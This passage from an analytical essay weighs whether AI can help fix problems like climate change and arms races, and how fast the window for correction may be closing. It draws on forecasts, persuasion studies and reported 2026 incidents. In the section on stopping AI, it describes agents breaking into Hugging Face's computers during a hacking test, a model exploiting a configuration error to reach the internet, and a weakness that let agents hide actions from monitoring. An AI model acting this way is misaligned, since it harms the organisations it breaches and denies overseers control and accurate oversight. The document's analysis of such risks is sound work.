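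Solar panels avoid most of this difficulty because their owners can use or sell the electricity. Unlike cheap carbon removal, cheap clean energy can therefore spread without much agreement. Oil exporters would lose money, but they would struggle to stop everyone else from buying clean energy. So AI research could achieve a lot on climate change even if governments cooperated no better than they do now, mainly through inventions that pay for themselves.

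### The ban on biological weapons

MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer that nobody developed biological weapons, but an agreement not to develop them is very hard to check. The 1972 treaty banning these weapons includes no routine inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it feared that inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets.

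AI could help with this objection. An AI inspector could read all a laboratory's records, report only whether it had found a violation, then erase everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a similar method for negotiations, in which AI delegates exchange their governments' secrets, announce any deal they reach, and erase the rest. In 1963, for example, talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. If both governments would privately have accepted five, such delegates could have discovered it, but they too would have failed if neither government had been willing to move.

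Each side would have to believe that the AI inspector erased what it read, and a government that distrusts a rival's inspectors won't readily trust the rival's software. Some governments also want the weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. AI could also make the ban easier to break, as well as easier to check, because rapid progress in biology would reduce the skill needed to make a dangerous pathogen.

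Amodei is much less hopeful that AI will help with conflict than with disease. He sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", because both sides of a conflict can use it. This concession is important because it comes from a leading optimist and because arms races are among the problems that most need correcting.

### An AI mediator

In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* that they had tested whether an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, could help people agree. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings like votes in a ranked-choice election. The members then vote on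 the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The study involved 5,734 people in the UK in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that the original team got similar results from a demographically representative sample. The results don't seem to have been independently replicated, and several of the machine's developers co-wrote both papers.

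A 56 percent preference is a modest lead. Speed may matter more, because the machine writes in seconds what takes a human mediator several minutes, and it could in principle handle thousands of opinions. But as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, participants would still have to read the drafts, write their criticisms and come back for the next round. They could send AI representatives to deliberate for them, but they would then have less chance to change their own minds.

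The designers also have some power over the result. In the study, the machine first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism. Tessler and colleagues note that designers could amplify minorities by changing the rule that combines the rankings. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites another objection, from Volpe, that a system built to maximise agreement may interfere with real deliberation, where people are free to keep disagreeing.

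The participants had very little at stake. Endorsing a paragraph about the voting age requires no sacrifice, while agreeing to pay for carbon removal could cost a country trillions of dollars. The experiment is fairly good evidence that AI can find common ground that people already share, but not that it can create common ground between people whose interests conflict.

### Correcting beliefs and implanting them

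Some disagreements persist because people hold false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talk with the chatbot GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against the theory with some of them and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. The arguments reduced people's confidence in their theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this as a reason to hope that AI could improve public reasoning.

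*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general power to persuade in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, an AI model or a human used text chat to try to persuade a stranger of a position on a British policy question. The stranger rated the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who helped choose the questions, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

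| Human persuader | Change in opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic | AI's lead over this group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

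AI seems to win mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. The researchers also cite studies in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them. A chatbot that can talk someone out of believing that NASA faked the Moon landings could therefore probably talk someone else into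 an equally false belief, and that person might come away feeling well informed.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to entrench or correct anyone's political beliefs permanently. The experiments didn't test daily conversations with a chatbot, which might have a different effect.

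People could protect themselves by becoming more suspicious of argument in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this too, because someone who dismisses every clever argument will also dismiss the correct ones. So far there is little sign of such suspicion, since labelling a message as AI-written hasn't made it less persuasive in experiments.

### Who directs the system

When interests are opposed, both sides can use AI. Imagine that reformers put 20 units of work into simplifying tax returns, tax-software companies put 80 into stopping them, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. AI then makes some of this work ten times as effective:

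| Who has the AI | Reformers' chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% |
| Both sides | 20% |
| Only the reformers | 71% |
| Only the companies | 2% |

AI that everyone can use equally would not change the balance in this contest. Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, campaigns and governments may be able to use more of it than their opponents. Even with equal access, the firms that build the models could decide which positions the models will produce arguments for. But cheap AI could also help a small charity compete with an organisation that can already afford professional persuaders.

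MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a politician's AI adviser could serve the politician's narrow interests, or it could refuse and offer only advice that benefits the public. It could flatter the politician or encourage second thoughts. They assume that in an open market users will prefer honest and truthful models. Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs, which is some reason to doubt this assumption.

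Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that support it. This answers the question of who should direct AI only if those governments remain democratic. Their leaders would control AI systems that could help them stay in office, so the plan depends on elections and courts that AI might weaken.

### Betting on superintelligence

Some people think the promise of AI justifies making an existing problem worse for a while. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, much of it from fossil fuels. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", as ITPro reported. Brandt and Lesser (2023), then Google's sustainability chief and the chair of Boston Consulting Group, had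 suggested that policies to enable AI might be among the most effective climate measures.

In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Schmidt had a large stake in AI companies and that people should ask whether AI's benefits were worth the gamble. Schmidt's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his bet conflicts with his own view that the world is missing its climate goals because people aren't organised. If that view is right, better inventions will help only if they are cheap enough for people to adopt with little organisation. Solar panels might meet this condition, but carbon removal probably wouldn't.

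*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, makes a broader case against such bets. It argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can increase. Bats and chimpanzees are good at different things, and a system excellent at language might lack the social skill or scientific creativity that a problem requires. A superintelligence with every possible ability might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change came too late. A more limited one could arrive sooner but lack the abilities needed.

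The chapter also argues that poverty and climate change are partly collective action problems. A solution would have to work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone, and one may not exist. The chapter concludes that nobody should worsen a known danger in the hope that superintelligence will fix it later.

The conclusion seems stronger than some of the arguments for it. The chapter's doubts about AI's abilities rest on sources from 2024 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Requiring a solution to be acceptable to everyone also sets too high a standard, since governments phased out leaded petrol over the objections of the companies that made it. But Schmidt's bet succeeds only if AI becomes capable enough, its inventions are cheap enough to spread, and both happen before the extra warming does permanent damage. If each of these had a 70 percent chance given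 the ones before it, the bet would have only a 34 percent chance of success. That is a reason to keep cutting emissions in the meantime and to supply data centres with clean power, though not to stop using AI to study the climate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more from superintelligence, but they also reject leaving every problem to it. Before it exists, someone could use a less advanced AI system to seize a government. The new rulers would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. Some bargains may also be possible only in advance. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share.

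### Remedies that people can withdraw

Nobody can be sure that a remedy designed by AI will work as intended, so it matters whether people can stop using it. Suppose a remedy will do either 10 units of good or 20 units of harm a year for 20 years. If people can withdraw it, they do so after one bad year, which limits the harm to 20 units instead of 400.

| Chance that it does harm | Expected benefit if permanent | Expected benefit if people can withdraw it |
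|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 134 |
| 40% | −40 | 112 |
| 50% | −100 | 90 |

Collingridge advises that even a remedy as likely to fail as to work can be worth trying if people can withdraw it. This favours some proposed uses of AI over others. Against malaria, Amodei mentions both a vaccine that people would need only once and gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population by themselves and could wipe out the mosquitoes. A gene drive would be easier to deliver because nobody would have to reach millions of patients. But it would be hard to recall once it had begun to spread, whereas health workers could stop giving a vaccine.

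Treaties are more difficult, because a promise is worth little if either side can drop it at will. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between two countries, possibly forever and even if both came to regret it. The countries could instead have the system stop whenever both governments agreed, which would let them correct a shared mistake without letting either one cheat alone.

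Whether a remedy continues to need AI also matters. People could keep making an Alzheimer's drug or a cheaper solar panel after switching off the AI that discovered it. But if AI runs a country's power grid, advises its ministers every day or enforces its treaties, switching it off also ends the remedy. The optimists' case is therefore most convincing for problems that persist because people lack knowledge, since AI is most likely to help with these and people could keep the benefits without depending on it.

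## Whether the time for correction is running out

People can wait for AI to help only if they will still be able to correct things when the help arrives. They may not be able to if Premise 3 is right that AI will, by default, become embedded in society before people have corrected today's large problems.

Past reforms give a rough idea of how fast societies correct their problems. Governments took 13 years to get from the first ozone warning to the Montreal Protocol, and Americans took 20 years to agree on fairer rules for donated kidneys. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles 72 years after the deaths in New Jersey. If a new effort began in December 2026 and took as long as the ozone effort, it would produce a treaty in late 2039.

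### Forecasts of capability

The best-known fast forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might come to do its own research and quickly surpass people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. It also forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest forecasting method starts with how much AI already speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2, which is an extra speed of 1. He guessed that this extra speed doubles every five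 months and that an automated coder would need a factor of 20, or an extra speed of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The answer depends heavily on both guesses:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Months for the extra speed to double | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | Late 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.2 | 10 | Early 2032 |

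A speed-up of 1.2 is the top of the range found in a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, so they don't predict what will happen if governments intervene.

In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but people remained in charge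 of the research.

Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, but even a true twelvefold gain in productivity could speed up progress much less. Suppose half the time needed to develop a new model is spent on work that AI does 12 times faster, and the other half on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run. Progress would then be about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, progress could only double.

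METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the conclusions, so outsiders can't check this finding. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

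The METR report led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows it down. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027. In the spring, Kokotajlo had already moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Forecasts that change this quickly can't support a precise deadline, though the latest change followed new evidence.

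The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a good forecasting record, gets much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives approximate overall chances:

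| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI is more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | AI is more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 |

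Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures come from a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They agreed that their probabilities weren't very far apart and that even a 20 percent chance required a serious plan.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. In the experts' forecasts, AGI has to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could have a dangerous system in its laboratory years before one meets those conditions. The institute also ran the survey in April and May, before METR's report. The panel has probably been too cautious about near-term progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours on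 8 May.

A reform as quick as the ozone treaty would have about an 80 percent chance of finishing before AGI according to the experts' figures, and a roughly even chance according to Erdil's. It would very probably come too late according to Kokotajlo's.

### How fast people come to rely on AI

A system can be very capable without being embedded. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people, about one in seven worldwide, used ChatGPT every week. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Americans were getting an estimated $172 billion a year of value from generative AI by early 2026, 54 percent more than a year earlier. Most of the tools cost them little or nothing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025,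 and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026.

These figures measure use better than dependence. A student who asks ChatGPT for recipes every week could easily do without it. Use by firms is more relevant to premise 3, because firms build their procedures around their tools. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reported that 22 percent of US firms used AI, up from 18 percent eight months earlier.

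If the share of US firms using AI keeps rising by six percentage points a year, it will reach half by 2031 and 90 percent by late 2037. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it will reach those levels in about 2030 and late 2035. Even then, some of these firms might use AI only to draft emails. So if AI surpasses human experts in 2027, people may still have several years before most of the economy depends on it. A few institutions, such as an army or a tax office, could come to depend on it sooner, and their dependence could matter more.

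### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is much more time than that. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of people and institutions adapting to those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people adopt new software especially slowly.

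They also warn against measuring AI adoption by the number of users. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect people to spend more of their time directing and checking it. People would then keep their influence and have many chances to correct mistakes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts partly agree. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to electricity's, but the same chance that it will be greater, comparable to that of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

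One reply is that AI companies can use a new model for their own research the day they finish training it, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, wouldn't slow progress in AI capabilities. Software also spreads faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in less than four years. And a capable system could help a firm redesign its procedures, the step that took factory owners so long.

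Slow adoption also does not protect against a system that escapes its developer's control. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had not adopted the OpenAI agents that broke into its computers in July 2026.

Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025 that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI. They also agreed that such an AGI would not be normal if it came soon and people deployed it. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether anyone will build it soon. The case for slow adoption is fairly strong for the AI that most firms use today, but weaker for the systems that premise 2 is about.

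### What 2026 showed about stopping

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July and began during a test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's agents. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's incident report, the company only worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but it didn't know it needed to until a week after the attack.

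The developers did stop some of their work afterwards. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, suspended outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

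This is good evidence that companies can still halt their most advanced systems, even when halting is expensive. But the pauses were short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. None of the pauses took away a service that hospitals or ministries relied on, so they did not really test entrenchment.

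Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

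### What governments and companies have done since

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, since Trump that same day ordered federal agencies to use the new term. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

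The signatories have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It will therefore be clear fairly soon whether the companies keep their promises. Four months from signing to minimum standards is very fast compared with the Montreal Protocol, but promises are also much easier to agree on when any company can drop them.

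In November Anthropic put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said no security incident prompted the delay. It will also wait 14 days after training a new model before using it in research on more capable ones, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

METR's estimate helps show how much such a delay slows progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and stops for six weeks a year, the yearly rate is still about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic would have to stop for about 25 weeks a year to return to its old rate. The delay probably slows progress even less than this calculation suggests, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

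Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of building AI depend on what developers and societies choose to do, so the odds are not fixed as they are in a roll of the dice. He wants laws that let regulators block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

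Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the companies regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, a company's pause is weak protection because the people who can end it lose money while it lasts.

AI has given governments another urgent problem. Around the start of December, US agencies and eight large technology companies urged everyone to switch quickly to new encryption, after advances in breaking the existing kinds. The White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat. But the US government had planned to take until 2035 to make the switch itself.

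### Claims of a deadline

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was asked in September 2026 how much time is left and answered "Maybe a year." Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' Japanese article *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026).

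Such statements refer to different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when someone builds a system with a given ability from the dates when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions stop making a practical difference, and when AI is visibly in charge. Months or years could separate these dates. He thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. He also warns against plans that would fail if the crucial events came after 2027.

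In September, Amodei asked for a delay of "an extra year or two" rather than predicting a date. Two more years might be enough to make laboratories more secure or to improve methods for checking what a model is doing, but would be far too short for a reform that takes as long as the ozone treaty did. A delay of that length would therefore do little for most of the problems in premise 1, unless people had nearly finished correcting them.

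A forecast like Christiano's is also hard to judge afterwards. If the chance of superintelligence is one in three every year, there is a 44 percent chance that it won't have arrived after two years. If it hasn't, many people would conclude that the warning had been false.

### Earlier last chances

Past warnings that time was running out give some reason for doubt. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. William and Paul Paddock had argued in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that America should stop sending food to countries they thought it couldn't save, including India. Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, far fewer than Ehrlich predicted, and India came to grow most of its own grain.

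Defenders of failed warnings sometimes say the warnings prompted people to prevent the disasters. This is partly true of ozone, where governments acted on what chemists told them, but it doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed prediction. Indian farmers were already planting the new high-yield wheat when his book came out, and he had said no emergency programme could prevent the famines.

People have misread other warnings:

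| Warning | What people often take it to mean | What it claimed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* (1972) | Resources would run out by 2000 | Growth would reach its limits within a century if trends continued |
| Noel Brown, a UN environment official (1989) | Rising seas would drown whole nations by 2000 | Governments had until about 2000 to act, or nations could drown later |
| UN climate panel's report on 1.5°C (2018) | The world would end in 12 years | Carbon dioxide emissions had to fall about 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot |

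Critics misread Brown when they mock him because the Maldives still exist. But his claim that the greenhouse effect would go beyond human control after those ten years was wrong, or at least much too simple, since policy has considerably lowered the expected warming since then. The climate panel's warning has held up best. Emissions didn't fall, and the chance to avoid a substantial overshoot was lost, though without the catastrophe many people expected to follow.

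A false deadline can do harm, because people who believe there is no time left may be more willing to accept a remedy that can't be undone. During India's state of emergency, officials who feared overpopulation sterilised more than six million men in a single year, many of whom were pressured into it. The birth rate would have kept falling without the sterilisations, which could rarely be reversed.

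The record should lower confidence in any particular date, but it is weaker evidence about whether a danger is real. Ehrlich extended a trend and overlooked changes in farming. People who warn about AI also extend trends, and they could be overlooking a bottleneck. But the acceleration METR measured and the attack on Hugging Face have already happened.

### Whether this is an unusual time

MacAskill made a more general case for doubt in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). The "hinge of history" is the period in which people can have the most influence over the long-run future. If civilisation lasts a million years, it will contain 10,000 centuries, and someone who knew nothing else would give each a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. For that person to think this century is more likely than not the hinge, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely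 if it is the hinge as if it isn't. MacAskill added that later generations will probably know more about how to do good, as people today know more than people did in 1600. This is a reason to save resources for them.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the starting assumption should favour early centuries. A disaster or a lock-in can happen only once, and if it is equally likely in every century before which it has not yet happened, it is more likely to come early than late. Suppose civilisation has existed for 100 centuries without such an event. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next century a chance of 1 in 102. Evidence that is 100 times as probable at the hinge as elsewhere would then raise the chance to about 50 percent. Under MacAskill's starting assumption, the same evidence would raise it only to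 1 percent.

There is also strong evidence that the present is unusual. Karnofsky calculated that if the world economy kept growing by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would have to support several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth can therefore last for only a small part of a long history, and people now live in that part. This makes it much less surprising that they would have unusual influence, though it doesn't prove that they do.

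The claim that the window for correction is closing also assumes less than the claim that we live at the hinge of history. It requires only that some opportunities for correction will end soon, not that this century is the most influential of all. Such opportunities end often. Nobody can bring back the people who died before London built its sewers, yet no one thinks the 1850s were the hinge of history. MacAskill's argument gives good reason to doubt that everything depends on the next few years, but much less reason to doubt that some problems will soon become harder to correct.

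### Sudden closing and rising cost

People who say that time is running out may mean that correction will suddenly become impossible, or that it will cost more every year. Suppose that under rising cost, a reform that costs 100 today gets 10 percent more expensive each year. Under sudden closing, its cost stays at 100 but there is a 10 percent chance each year that the opportunity disappears:

| Years of delay | Rising cost: price of the reform | Sudden closing: chance that it is too late |
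|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% |
| 5 | 161 | 41% |
| 10 | 259 | 65% |
| 20 | 673 | 88% |

Delay is harmful whether reform gets steadily harder or the chance to reform closes suddenly. In the first case, a society that has wasted ten years can still carry out the reform if it is willing to spend more effort and money. In the second, it may be too late to act, however much the society is willing to spend.

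Most of the evidence about reliance on AI suggests that correction will get gradually harder. Firms adopt AI a few percent at a time, and each one that reorganises its work around AI makes it a little harder to remove. For correction to become impossible suddenly would require something like a system able to resist it or a ruler who no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The evidence for that is mostly argument and forecast, although METR's findings make the possibility harder to dismiss for the next few years.

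Gradual change can also hide a sudden limit, like the point at which the workers in the earlier strike example could no longer outlast the government. If AI has such limits, people are unlikely to know in advance when they will reach them, so a yearly risk of reaching one describes their position better than a deadline.

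## What should be done first if time is limited

A government that could lose the ability to correct its mistakes in any year can't plan to finish correcting them by a known deadline, so it has to decide what to do first. If the premises of the closing window hold only in part, so that people can correct large problems but only slowly, and AI gets harder to remove each year, the government must also act before it knows how dangerous AI is. Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s.

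### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A planner who leaves the land wild can still develop it next year, but development is hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is a reason to develop less than the average costs and benefits suggest, even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks. The French economist Claude Henry independently published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". Economists call the extra value of keeping other choices open "option value".

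Suppose a government can embed an AI system in its tax office now, for an immediate benefit of 10. Later the system is equally likely to turn out well, which adds another 100, or badly, which subtracts 100.

| Choice | If it turns out well | If it turns out badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embed now, with no way to remove it | 110 | −90 | 10 |
| Embed now, and remove it if the result is bad | 110 | 10 | 60 |
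| Wait until the result is known | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then embed it anyway | 100 | −100 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 40 more than embedding the system permanently, but only if the government finds out in the meantime which result to expect. If it learns nothing, it loses the early benefit of 10 and gains nothing in return, unless it uses the time for repairs. If engineers cut the chance of a bad result from 50 to 40 percent, the government could expect 20 from waiting even if it learned nothing. Being able to remove the system is worth more than any of these delays, because the government gets the early benefit and still avoids the bad result.

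The example assumes that removal always works and that the government notices the bad result before it does any harm. If removal may fail, the size of the possible disaster matters a great deal:

| Chance that removal works | Expected value if a bad result costs 100 | Expected value if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 |
| 98% | 59 | 50 |
| 80% | 50 | −40 |
| 50% | 35 | −190 |
| 0% | 10 | −440 |

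Waiting until the result is known is still worth 50 in both columns. For a tax office, a removal plan that works four times out of five is therefore as good as waiting. If the disaster would be ten times as bad, the plan has to work 98 times out of 100. Someone can therefore, without contradiction, want hospitals to try removable AI tools quickly and want nobody to build a superintelligence yet.

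A government that waits also needs a way to learn about a system without embedding it. Collingridge thought that many harms appear only once people use a technology widely. If he was right, a government that only waits may learn very little. It would learn more from a trial in one town, with the old procedures still running elsewhere.

### Repairing collective behaviour first

Those who compare ideologies and corporations to misaligned superintelligences want people to work on their own thinking first. They argue that no individual can align an AGI, just as no individual can end a war, and that people who try to act on that scale out of desperation usually end up serving some movement's aims. Individuals can at least choose what they read and which causes they support. If enough people thought clearly, humanity might find the will to deal with AI.

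Critics reply that the researchers who have contributed most to AI safety worked mainly on specific problems, without first trying to free themselves from harmful ideas. One answer is that they were already unusually free of such ideas, but this is hard to test because anyone who succeeds can be called clear-headed afterwards. The advice also takes a long time to follow. Even the ozone treaty took 13 years, and its negotiators didn't have to change how the public thinks.

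As a narrower, more practical step, a ministry could write down, before it adopts an AI system, which results would make it stop using the system. The ministry would then find it harder to explain away a bad result once its staff had got used to the system. It would be copying forecasters who make predictions that events can prove wrong. These forecasters get regular correction, even if they read as much misleading news as everyone else.

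### Barring or slowing superintelligence

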